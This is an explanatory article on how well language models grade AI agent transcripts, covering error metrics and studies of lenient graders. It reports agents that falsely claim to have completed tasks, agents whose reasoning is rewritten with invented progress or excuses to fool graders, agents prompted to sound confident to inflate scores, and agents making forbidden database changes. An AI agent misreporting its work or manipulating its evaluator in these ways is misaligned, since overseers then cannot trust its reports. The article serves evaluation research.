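# Reliability of language models as graders of AI agent behaviour

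## How a language model grades an agent's transcript, and how its errors are measured

A language-model grader is a language model that reads the record of what an AI agent did and judges it, usually on whether the agent finished its task and whether it behaved acceptably. Much of the literature calls the model a judge and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Researchers use graders to score benchmarks and to select good runs as training data. Companies use them to check agents that already deal with customers. People also use the verdicts to compare models and decide whether to release them, so it matters how often a grader is wrong and whether it tends to pass bad runs or fail good ones.

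### Agents and transcripts

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a customer database, to pursue a goal over many steps. In a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model received a system message that set out its role and a user message with the task. It then wrote a message that could contain hidden reasoning, a comment and a call to a tool. Software ran the tool and returned the output, and the cycle repeated until the agent submitted the correct answer or used up its budget of text.

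The transcript, also called a trajectory, is the ordered record of that loop. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, define it for agents that operate a web browser as the sequence

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action and each r is the agent's stated reason for the action. The observations come from the environment, but the reasons are the agent's own account, and that account can be false. A developer's guide to testing agents, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a booking agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked". Whether a reservation exists in the airline's database is a separate fact, which the guide calls the outcome.

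### Why people grade with a model

When the correct outcome of a task is known in advance, a program can compare the final state of the environment with a stored correct state. This state check involves no language model. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but someone has to write down the correct state for every task, and the comparison can be too rigid. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 browser runs and found that the benchmarks' rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. In one task, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check required the exact string "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. State checks cannot grade real customers' requests on a live service, because nobody has stored a correct final state for them.

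A state check also covers only the end of the run. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that agents with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, and that an agent may fail because it refused the task, not because it lacked the skill. When the institute examined its own transcripts, it found that in at least 30% of its attempts, one model had refused to engage with the task. These refusals had all counted as failures in the pass rate.

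People can read transcripts and notice such things, but slowly. The institute's exercise produced 6,390 transcripts from nine models, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Anthropic therefore recommends programmatic checks where possible, language models where necessary, and human reviewers mainly for validation.

### A single grading call

Lù and colleagues describe a grader as receiving a goal, a trajectory and a list of questions, and returning estimates of an expert's answers. In practice, the prompt has four parts.

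The goal is the instruction that the agent received. The transcript follows, often in shortened form. The rubric comes next and contains the written criteria, which may be one question ("did the agent achieve the goal?") or a checklist. The last part is the decision rule, which covers cases that the transcript does not settle. Suppose an agent called a mail tool and the transcript breaks off before the tool's reply. Given the same evidence and rubric, a grader will fail this run under the rule "fail unless the transcript proves success" and pass it under the rule "pass unless the transcript proves failure". Anthropic advises letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information. Many prompts contain no decision rule, so the model follows its own default.

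*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) documents one such set-up in full. The agents handled customer requests in tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline and a shop. The grader, OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini, received every message and tool call, but the software cut each tool result to 600 characters and reduced any transcript above 12,000 characters to its beginning and end. The grader saw neither the correct final state nor the company's policy. It returned pass or fail with a short rationale. Im called it twice per run and counted the run as a pass when the two verdicts differed. This tie-break is also a decision rule, although it is not in the prompt. It had little effect here. Ties occurred in about 2% of runs, and other ways of settling them changed agreement with human labels by at most 0.018.

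A rubric can require a completion verdict, on whether the agent achieved the goal, and a safety verdict, on whether it avoided harmful, forbidden or unauthorised actions. A single overall "pass" would not show which question the grader had answered. Lù and colleagues ask the two questions separately, so an agent that buys the requested product along with several others can succeed at the task and still be marked for side effects. Im had two people label 120 runs for task correctness, compliance with the policy, and whether each change to the database should have happened. They judged 68 runs correct on the task but only 55 correct on all three counts, so in 13 runs the agent completed the task correctly but broke the policy or made a change it should not have made. Im chose the 120 runs partly because automatic evaluators disagreed about them, so the proportion does not apply to agents in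 general.

### Reasoning-trained graders

Any language model can be a grader, whether or not it is reasoning-trained. Developers make a reasoning-trained model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving many problems and leads it to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A non-reasoning model has not had this training, but it may still write a few sentences of explanation before its verdict if prompted to, as several graders in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* did. A written rationale therefore does not show that a grader is reasoning-trained.

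Many reasoning-trained models have a reasoning effort setting, which influences how much they reason before they answer but does not fix the amount. The AI Security Institute set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models it tested as agents, with up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per message. Two models from one developer hardly used the allowance, while two from another wrote about as much reasoning as ordinary output. Those models date from May 2025 or earlier, but because models can differ this way at the same setting, a comparison of graders at "low" and "high" effort should include how much reasoning each one produced.

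### Consistency and validity

A grader is consistent if it returns the same verdict when it reads the same transcript again, and valid if the verdict is right. Consistency is poor evidence of quality, though people often report it as such and measuring it takes only a second call. Im's grader gave the same verdict again on 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with the benchmark's state check on 56.2%.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) explains why repeating a grader's calls cannot replace a test of validity. Repeated calls with one prompt differ only in the random choice of words, so they measure that randomness and miss any error the grader makes every time. More elaborate statistics fail similarly when they are computed without reference labels, the verdicts that a test treats as correct. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point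 checklists and computed KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency from educational testing. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so it mostly reflected the set of answers. Only comparison with correct labels showed that the grader was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present. The answers were far simpler than agent transcripts, but the same reasoning applies to transcripts.

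### Counting the errors

A grader can make two kinds of error, measured against the reference labels. A false pass is a run labelled a failure that the grader passed, and a false fail is a run labelled a success that the grader failed.

In an invented set of 100 runs, 90 succeeded and 10 failed. Grader A passes all 100. Grader B catches 8 of the 10 failures and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 successes.

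| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 10 | 2 |
| False fails | 0 | 9 |
| Agreement with the labels | 90% | 89% |
| Precision of "pass" | 90% | 98% |
| Recall of successes | 100% | 90% |
| Precision of "fail" | undefined | 47% |
| Recall of failures | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

Precision is the share of a grader's verdicts of a given type that are correct. Grader B passed 83 runs, and 81 of those passes were correct. Recall is the share of runs with a given outcome that the grader identifies. B identified 8 of the 10 failures. Both measures depend on which outcome one is looking for. Lù and colleagues report precision for "pass" because a false pass puts a bad example into the training data, whereas a safety team would want recall for failures. Grader A scores respectably on the measures for "pass" even though it is useless.

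Agreement has the same weakness, and Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of passes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Grader A passes 100% of runs and the labels pass 90%, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. Grader B passes 83% of runs, so chance agreement is 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.10 = 0.764. Its observed agreement is 0.89, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. Grader B is much better than Grader A, even though its observed agreement is slightly lower.

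Im found that always answering "compliant" would agree with the human labels on policy compliance in 68.8% of runs, after weighting the sample to represent all 2,160 runs. None of the four automatic evaluators in the main comparison agreed with them more often.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Grader B's two false passes are 2% of all runs but 20% of the failed ones. Im's false-pass, false-fail and agreement figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all runs. Other works divide by only the failed or only the successful runs.

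*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, checks its grader in a way that is typical today. Two people annotated 50 runs each, and the grader matched them on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. This agreement is strong, but the figures don't show whether the remaining errors were too lenient or too strict. Because only one person annotated each run, they also don't show how often people would have agreed with each other.

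Disagreement among human labellers limits what any such test can establish. In Lù and colleagues' study, experts agreed on success in 89.3% of the runs that two of them labelled. Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance 74.2% of the time, even after meeting to align their criteria. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.306, because after the meeting both answered "compliant" so often that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. They settled the remaining disputes by discussion. A grader's measured agreement with experts also depends on how the test combines their opinions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority 51% of the time.

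Kappa also depends on the share of runs that are failures. Suppose grader B catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes. If half of the runs are failures, its kappa is 0.70. At one failure in ten it is 0.53, and at one in a hundred it is 0.12, although the grader's error rates have not changed. Kappas from test sets with different failure rates are therefore not comparable, and a grader with the same error rates on both will have a lower kappa on safety tests, where violations tend to be rare, than on completion tests.

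### Strictness and discrimination

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that does not have this defect. Let h be the share of bad runs that the grader catches and f the share of good runs that it wrongly fails. Youden's J, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests, is

J = h − f

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that ignores the transcript has a J of 0, whether it passes every run, fails every run or decides at random. Grader B has a J of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, whatever the mix of runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of h and 1 − f, is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

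J also determines how much a grader shrinks the difference between two agents' failure rates. If an agent fails in a share x of its runs, the grader will report a failure rate of hx + f(1 − x). For two agents that fail 10% and 30% of the time, grader B reports 17% and 31%, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14, which is 20 times J. Formulas exist to correct this distortion when h and f are known. The calculation assumes that h and f are the same for both agents, and Collot and colleagues warn that this assumption fails if, for instance, a grader favours the output of related models.

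The reason to keep h and f apart is that two different things can raise h. A grader may become better at telling bad runs from good ones, which is discrimination. Or it may simply fail more runs of every kind, which is strictness. An early model in *Judging the Judges* (2024) makes the difference easy to see. Assume that a grader judges a share P of runs correctly and decides the others by a weighted coin that comes up "fail" with probability q. Then

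h = P + (1 − P)q
f = (1 − P)q
J = h − f = P

J, the share of bad runs the grader catches minus the share of good runs it wrongly fails, does not depend on the coin's weight, q. With P at 0.5 and q at 0.4, the grader catches 70% of bad runs and wrongly fails 20% of good ones. With q at 0.6, the grader is stricter, catching 80% and wrongly failing 30%, but J is still 0.5.

Plain agreement is a confusing measure of this change in strictness because the result depends on the share of bad runs in the test set. Agreement falls from 79% to 71% when one run in ten is bad, stays at 75% when half are bad, and rises from 71% to 79% when nine in ten are bad.

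Psychologists draw the distinction with signal detection theory, and some recent work on language models follows them. The theory treats the grader as having a quantity of evidence against each run and a threshold above which it fails the run. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)
c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

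Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart the grader places good and bad runs, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. A lower c means a stricter grader. In the example above, d′ is 1.37 before and after, while c moves from 0.16 to −0.16. J can change even when d′ does not. If the threshold moved further, until this grader caught 90% of bad runs, the same d′ would imply that it wrongly failed 47% of good ones, and J would drop to 0.43. Because an extreme threshold alone can lower J, it is safer to report h and f alongside any summary. Reporting them also lets readers weigh the two kinds of error for themselves, since J gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed failures and a percentage point of wrongly failed successes, and few users would.

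*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a grader can become much stricter without getting better at catching errors. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, each either correct or containing one planted error. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its checking the recommending assistant appeared to give, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. The reviewers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors throughout, which left almost no room for added strictness to help. Yet in the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew longer. Labelling the evidence sharply reduced these wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them. The study tested single recommendations, not agent transcripts.

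Im gives a small example from actual transcripts. OpenAI's reasoning-trained model gpt-5.6 Sol graded the same 120 labelled runs twice, once without the company's policy in its prompt and once with it. In 11 of the runs, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. Adding the policy raised the number of these that the grader caught from 5 to 11, but it also raised the number of fully correct runs that the grader failed from 11 to 40 out of 55. J was 0.25 without the policy and 0.27 with it.

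## Why graders accept failed runs as successes

When judging whether an agent finished its task, most graders are more likely to pass a failed run than to fail a successful one. This is partly because they often accept the agent's own account of what it did, and partly because they cannot check facts that are missing from the transcript.

### Leniency across 27 graders

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade the same 1,019 runs of agents that operate a computer. The agents worked in a web browser, on an Android phone, or on a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, for up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each run independently. They were unanimous on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers together settled the label or discarded the run for the rest. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures. The annotators failed a run with a correct answer if the agent had guessed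 or relied on prior knowledge without checking it in the environment. The graders' prompt contained the same rule.

Each grader read the task, the full text of the agent's actions and stated reasoning, and the last five screenshots, then returned success or failure. Sun and colleagues plot each grader's recall of failures against its recall of successes, which separates lenient graders from strict ones. Of the 27 graders, 23 recognised a larger share of the successes than of the failures. The other four, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2, recognised a larger share of the failures, though the difference was slight for GPT-5. The table gives results for seven graders on the full set and on a harder subset. J is the sum of the two recalls minus 1.

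| Grader | Recall of successes | Recall of failures | J | Recall of successes, hard subset | Recall of failures, hard subset | J, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.80 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 0.80 | 66.3% | 67.7% | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 0.78 | 90.7% | 45.5% | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 0.68 | 47.7% | 64.6% | 0.12 |
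| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 0.66 | 90.7% | 17.2% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 0.65 | 30.2% | 77.3% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 0.46 | 98.8% | 1.5% | 0.00 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 have almost the same J, but GPT-4o is more lenient. It accepted 31% of the failed runs and rejected 3% of the successful ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 8% and rejected 27%. The weakest graders were both lenient and poor at telling successful runs from failed ones. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, accepted more than half of the failed runs. Even the two best graders accepted 11% and 12% of them.

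The hard subset contains 284 runs, and annotators had disagreed on most of them. About 70% are failures, many of which read like completed tasks. The best accuracy on the subset was 69.7%, which a grader could match by failing every run, so recall on successes and failures is more informative than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 was about equally good at recognising successes and failures, whereas GPT-4o recognised only about one failure in six. Because Sun and colleagues chose these runs for their difficulty, the figures do not estimate error rates in ordinary use. The labels may also be less reliable than in the full set. Senior reviewers corrected 18 labels when they re-examined 373 candidates for the subset.

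Failures visible only on the screen were the hardest for graders to catch. In one run, the agent misread a figure on a Yahoo Finance page. In another, it entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero from nonzero source data. Graders caught planning errors more often because these tend to show in the text.

Sun and colleagues also had a model sort the wrong verdicts by type, and people checked its categories. In two-thirds of the errors, the grader passed an unfinished task, typically because the agent claimed to have finished it. Sun and colleagues add that this was every grader's most common error and made up at least 48% of its mistakes. That claim is plausible for the lenient graders, which are the majority, but it does not fit GPT-5.2, whose recalls imply that it wrongly failed about 119 successes and wrongly passed only about 45 failures.

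The graders were also lenient about side effects. For each run they judged successful, they rated whether the agent had done anything outside the task, such as leaving an unwanted item in a shopping cart. Most gave almost every run the top rating. The best grader on this question, GPT-5.5, reached a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 50% for always giving the same rating.

The leniency also appeared on OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks with programmed checks of the outcome. In 88% of the disagreements between eight graders and these checks, the grader passed a run that the check failed. The problem was worse in longer runs. Past 16 steps, agreement with the checks fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that the graders passed rose from 20% to 37%. Some of these apparent false passes may be real successes, because programmed checks can be too strict.

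### Earlier evidence from web agents

In 2025, Lù and colleagues found both lenient graders and overly strict rule-based checks. They tested 12 graders, most of them built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that generation, which newer ones have since replaced. No grader's precision on success exceeded 70%, so experts had labelled as failures about three in ten of the runs that even the best grader passed. The benchmarks' rule-based checks missed many real successes but had a higher precision, 83.8%.

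The 70% figure partly reflects how weak the agents were. Precision on success falls when most runs are failures, and on the three main benchmarks the experts judged only 0% to 55% of each agent's runs successful. A grader with the same error rates would have higher precision on a stronger agent. The recalls in *OSReward* don't depend on the share of runs that succeed, so they are the better guide to current graders.

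Lù and colleagues also compared the success rates each method assigned to the same agents. The table shows three of them on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |

The grader overestimated every agent's success rate here, but by different amounts. It added 8 points to GPT-4o's rate and 19 to Qwen2.5-VL's. As a result, it ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts had placed Qwen2.5-VL 9 points below. The rule-based checks also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. Applying the same correction for leniency to every agent would not have restored the experts' order. On WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, however, the grader underestimated two of the four agents.

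Many of the false passes came from a missed detail in the instruction. One user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right product but stopped after adding it to the cart, and the grader wrote that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent had to apply a search filter. After several failed attempts, it said it had succeeded, although no filter was active, and the grader repeated the claim in its rationale.

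### The agent's account as a cause of false passes

Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the weight that graders give to text. They reran twelve graders with part of the input missing. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of the verdicts. Changes to the screenshots, such as showing three instead of five, moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of the verdicts. That is no more than random variation, since 6% to 9% of verdicts changed when a grader read the same input again with some randomness in its output.

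This experiment shows that verdicts depend heavily on the text, but not that the agent's claims cause false passes. The graders were less accurate without the text, so it helps them on balance, and the actions appear to matter more than the reasoning. The screenshot tests also kept at least one image.

Lù and colleagues tested one small model, GPT-4o mini, as a grader with and without the final page. Seeing the page did little to help it identify failed runs. Its precision on success was 60.7% when it saw neither a screenshot nor the page's underlying structure, and between 61.5% and 64.5% when it saw one or both. The page helped more with recognising successes, raising recall from 74% to between 78% and 86%.

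*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests this more directly by changing only the agent's account. The researchers assembled 800 browser runs, 300 of them from the collection of Lù and colleagues. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's reasoning at each step of the failed runs and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine models then graded the original and rewritten transcripts. Any change in verdict must come from the new wording or from randomness in the grader.

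The researchers tried five kinds of rewriting. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more deliberate. The other three made the agent report progress that had not occurred, blame invented problems with the website, or reinterpret the task so that its actions seemed to fit.

Invented progress had the largest effect. GPT-4o passed 29% of the failed runs when it read the original reasoning, and adding invented progress to the reasoning raised this share by 27 points. GPT-4o reversed 42% of its correct fail verdicts. The "up to 90%" in the abstract is the relative increase, roughly 27 points on a base of 29. A confident style with no new claims raised the share of false passes by 5 to 10 points.

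Stronger graders were more resistant to the rewriting, but it still changed some of their verdicts. OpenAI's reasoning-trained o4-mini passed 6.4% of the failed runs before rewriting and about 14% after. Graders with similar accuracy on the original transcripts differed in how easily rewriting changed their verdicts, so accuracy on ordinary transcripts was a poor predictor of resistance.

In one example, a grader overlooked evidence in the transcript. The agent had to find a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30 to April 2, but it clicked on March 31. With the agent's original reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the wrong date and failed the run. In the rewritten version, the agent claimed that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed it. The grader passed this version, although the transcript still included the click on March 31.

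In other runs, rewriting the agent's reasoning led graders to lower the requirement. One agent had reviewed only some of the relevant search results, but the rewritten reasoning described its work as systematic, and the grader passed it. Another had failed to identify a hotel and submitted a contact form instead. The rewritten reasoning attributed the failure to the website, and the grader accepted the form as a success.

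GPT-4o accepted false claims even when the contrary evidence was also text. When the researchers replaced each screenshot with a written description, invented progress still raised its false passes by 17.5 points. The increase was smaller than with screenshots, which suggests that difficulty reading images contributes to these errors, but it does not fully explain them.

GPT-5 supplied the reference labels for 500 of the study's 800 runs. The researchers had checked it against one person's labels on 50 runs, and it matched all of them. But the precision and recall reported for two other models imply that at most four of those 50 runs were successes, so the check barely tests whether GPT-5 marks successful runs as failures. This weakness affects the absolute rates of false passes more than the main result, since the rewriting could not turn a failed run into a successful one.

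In a separate part of the study, the agent chose its own words during the run. Two versions of a browser agent, both based on GPT-5 mini, attempted 50 tasks. The researchers told one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and a second grader, GLM-4.1V, overestimated it by 19.6. A developer who compared agents by such scores could therefore favour an agent because it sounds confident, even if it completes no more tasks.

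Removing the agent's reasoning from the transcript made graders miss more real successes, because they use the reasoning to understand what the actions were for. Without it, recall fell by up to 13 points for o4-mini. Warning the grader not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. Across the graders, strong warnings or the removal of the reasoning lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that these measures mostly make a grader stricter and do little to help it tell real progress from false.

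### False claims of success in customer service

Rewritten transcripts show that false claims can mislead a grader, but not how often agents make such claims unprompted. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts them in 9,876 public runs from tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. The state check had marked 1,730 runs as failures. In 616 of these (36%), the agent's last message claimed that it had completed the request, for example that a refund had gone through when the database contained none. Advani calls this a false success. In another 753, the agent admitted that it could not complete the task or handed the customer over to a person. The remaining 361 were ambiguous.

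False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, which may discourage or expose a false claim. Advani is cautious about this explanation because only one domain has this feature. The share also varied by model family, from 13% to 79% of failures.

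Advani then tested whether graders could tell false successes from real ones. The sample had 295 runs, split roughly equally among false successes, real successes and admitted failures. The graders were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and two reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani combined into a score for how suspicious the run was.

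Graders were scored by AUROC, the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. No combination of grader and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the benchmark's full specification of the task. AUROC depends only on how a grader ranks the runs, so a grader that ranked them correctly but was too lenient would still have scored well. The low scores therefore indicate that the graders were poor at telling false successes from real ones.

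Advani attributes the failure to confident closing messages. Runs that contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Results from the other prompts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. One prompt removed the final message, and another removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool output. Neither change raised any grader above 0.65. If the agent's claims were the only problem, removing them should have helped much more.

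The transcripts did contain some usable information. A simple statistical classifier that Advani trained on word and word-pair frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen tasks. However, the comparison favours the classifier, because it learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark and Advani had selected the false successes partly by the phrases in their last message.

A second test, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, supports a weaker conclusion than Advani draws from it. The best grader scored 0.54, but the test compared false successes with admitted failures and included no completed tasks. A perfect grader would label every run "not completed" and have no basis for separating the two groups, so a score near 0.5 is compatible with good grading.

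### When the transcript lacks the evidence

A grader may also accept a false claim because nothing in its input contradicts it. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) reconstructed such a case from the collection of Lù and colleagues. The task was to open the page of the product in the second row and second column of a grid. An agent based on Qwen2.5-VL clicked on the second item in the first row, while one based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked on the correct item. Both runs ended on a product page, but the grader could not tell which page was correct because its transcript did not show where each product had been in the grid.

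The grader, Astra, passed both runs when the prompt asked for the more likely outcome and failed both when the prompt required support in the record. Wang and colleagues then added archived layout information that linked each grid position to a product and its page. With this information, Astra failed the Qwen2.5-VL run and passed the Claude run under both prompts. Repeating information already in the transcript did not have this effect. Earlier screenshots were not enough either, because the requested position was outside the visible part of the page.

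Lù and colleagues had described what appears to be the same Qwen2.5-VL run as an example of a grader trusting the agent. The agent wrote that its product was in the second row and second column, and their GPT-4o grader agreed. Both explanations can be true, since the agent's statement filled a gap in the evidence. Wang and colleagues left the agent's reasoning in place when they added the layout, so in this case a grader given the relevant fact could reject a false claim it had previously accepted. The Beppu example shows that graders don't always do this, although it involved an older model.

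Missing evidence can also lead a grader to fail a successful run. In another task, the user requested a "Development Laptop (PC)", and the order confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. When asked for the more likely outcome, Astra judged this to be the wrong product and failed the Qwen2.5-VL agent. Astra passed the run after Wang and colleagues added the shop's product page to the evidence, which showed that both names referred to the same item.

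The fact the grader lacked was often in the archive. Wang and colleagues examined 59 runs whose verdicts contributed to a difference between the two prompts and found relevant evidence for 52. Their experiments covered only a few tasks in detail, so they do not show how many false passes better records would prevent. The prompt can also leave out information the grader needs. Im's grader missed forbidden database changes until it received the company's policy.

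### Grading every step

A grader that must account for each step has less chance to rely on the agent's final summary. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of grading on 305 desktop tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals. Each subgoal depended on the ones before it. For every step of a run, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, they also recorded whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The model graders answered the same questions after reading the whole run, with all its screenshots, in a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept requests that large, so the results cover one model family.

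The researchers scored the answers with macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The table compares the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, with a second human annotator.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
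| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Over whole runs, the grader gave the correct final status for 94.1% of the subgoals, close to the second human's 95.6%. Its estimate of the share of completed subgoals was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for the human. These results look better than those in *OSReward*, but the tasks, graders and amount of visual evidence all differed, so the step-by-step questions may not explain the improvement.

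The step-level score for completion is also somewhat inflated. The researchers counted a grader's answer about completion only where it had already judged the subgoal, its feasibility and the step's progress correctly, which excludes many of the steps it misunderstood. The published averages do not separate false passes from false fails on completion.

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly erred towards judging subgoals feasible. It judged the subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of cases, while the human annotators did so in 15.3%, for instance because the required menu option did not exist. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, since an option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. But the two human annotators agreed well on it, with a kappa of 0.85, so ambiguity can account for only a small part of the gap.

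## Reading a rubric to the letter or crediting a reasonable attempt

A grader can know exactly what an agent did and still have to decide whether it was enough. Suppose the rubric requires the agent to save its report as "summary.pdf", and the agent saves it as "report.pdf". Under a literal reading, a run passes a criterion only if it meets the exact wording, so this run fails it. Under effort credit, the grader gives full or partial marks because the agent met the criterion's purpose or made a reasonable attempt.

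Meeting a task's purpose and making an attempt are different grounds for credit. A grader can sensibly credit an agent that saved a report under the wrong filename but not one that honestly explained that the disk was full, because only the first agent left the user with a report.

The wording of the criteria, how verdicts are combined into a score, and the rule for unclear cases can make a grader more literal or more generous. The choice of model also matters, because two models given the same rubric can differ widely in strictness.

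### Two instructions applied to one transcript

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested models on 223 professional tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to grade the answers. The grader was instructed to pass an answer on a criterion if it addressed the criterion's substance, even imperfectly. An answer that discussed misaligned incentives could pass a criterion about them without using the term "principal-agent problem". The grader received one criterion at a time, so it could not excuse a failure on one because the rest of the answer was good.

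*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite default. Models read ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and wrote a planning brief. A grader then checked the brief against 74 to 170 items written by experts. It gave no partial credit and failed any item that the brief did not clearly satisfy.

Both benchmarks grade written answers, but the same instructions could apply to an agent's transcript. In an invented example, an office agent receives the request "Move Thursday's team meeting to 2 p.m. and let everyone know." The criterion reads "The agent emails every attendee the new time." The agent opens the calendar, changes the start time and ticks the option to notify attendees, but never opens the email program. The calendar returns "6 of 6 attendees notified of new time".

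KWBench's instruction implies a pass because everyone now knows the new time, while MA-Bench's implies a fail because the transcript does not clearly show an email. The table adds two variations, one with a reworded criterion and one with a less informative calendar reply.

| Criterion | Calendar's reply | KWBench's instruction | MA-Bench's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent emails every attendee the new time" | "6 of 6 attendees notified of new time" | Pass | Fail |
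| "Every attendee receives notice of the new time" | "6 of 6 attendees notified of new time" | Pass | Pass |
| "Every attendee receives notice of the new time" | "Event updated" | Probably pass | Fail |

In the first row, the instructions give the criterion different meanings, and rewording it removes the conflict. In the last row, the criterion is clear but there is little evidence. Rewording cannot fix that, so the verdict depends on how much proof the decision rule requires.

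### Criteria and equivalent solutions

A grader told to be generous may still not be. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared automated graders with experts at judging websites that models had built in response to users' requests. One rubric required a star rating for "Demonstration", and the page had a rating for "Presentation" that served the same purpose. The instructions were to accept an equivalent feature even if its text differed. A human passed the page, but a language model and an agent that interacted with the page failed it.

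Li and colleagues report that graders often made this error, which they attribute to a weak grasp of what a requirement is for. Their main text gives this example but no error rate. They separate reasoning and non-reasoning graders when reporting overall agreement with experts, but not when discussing literal reading. The example shows that the error occurs, but not whether reasoning training affects how common it is.

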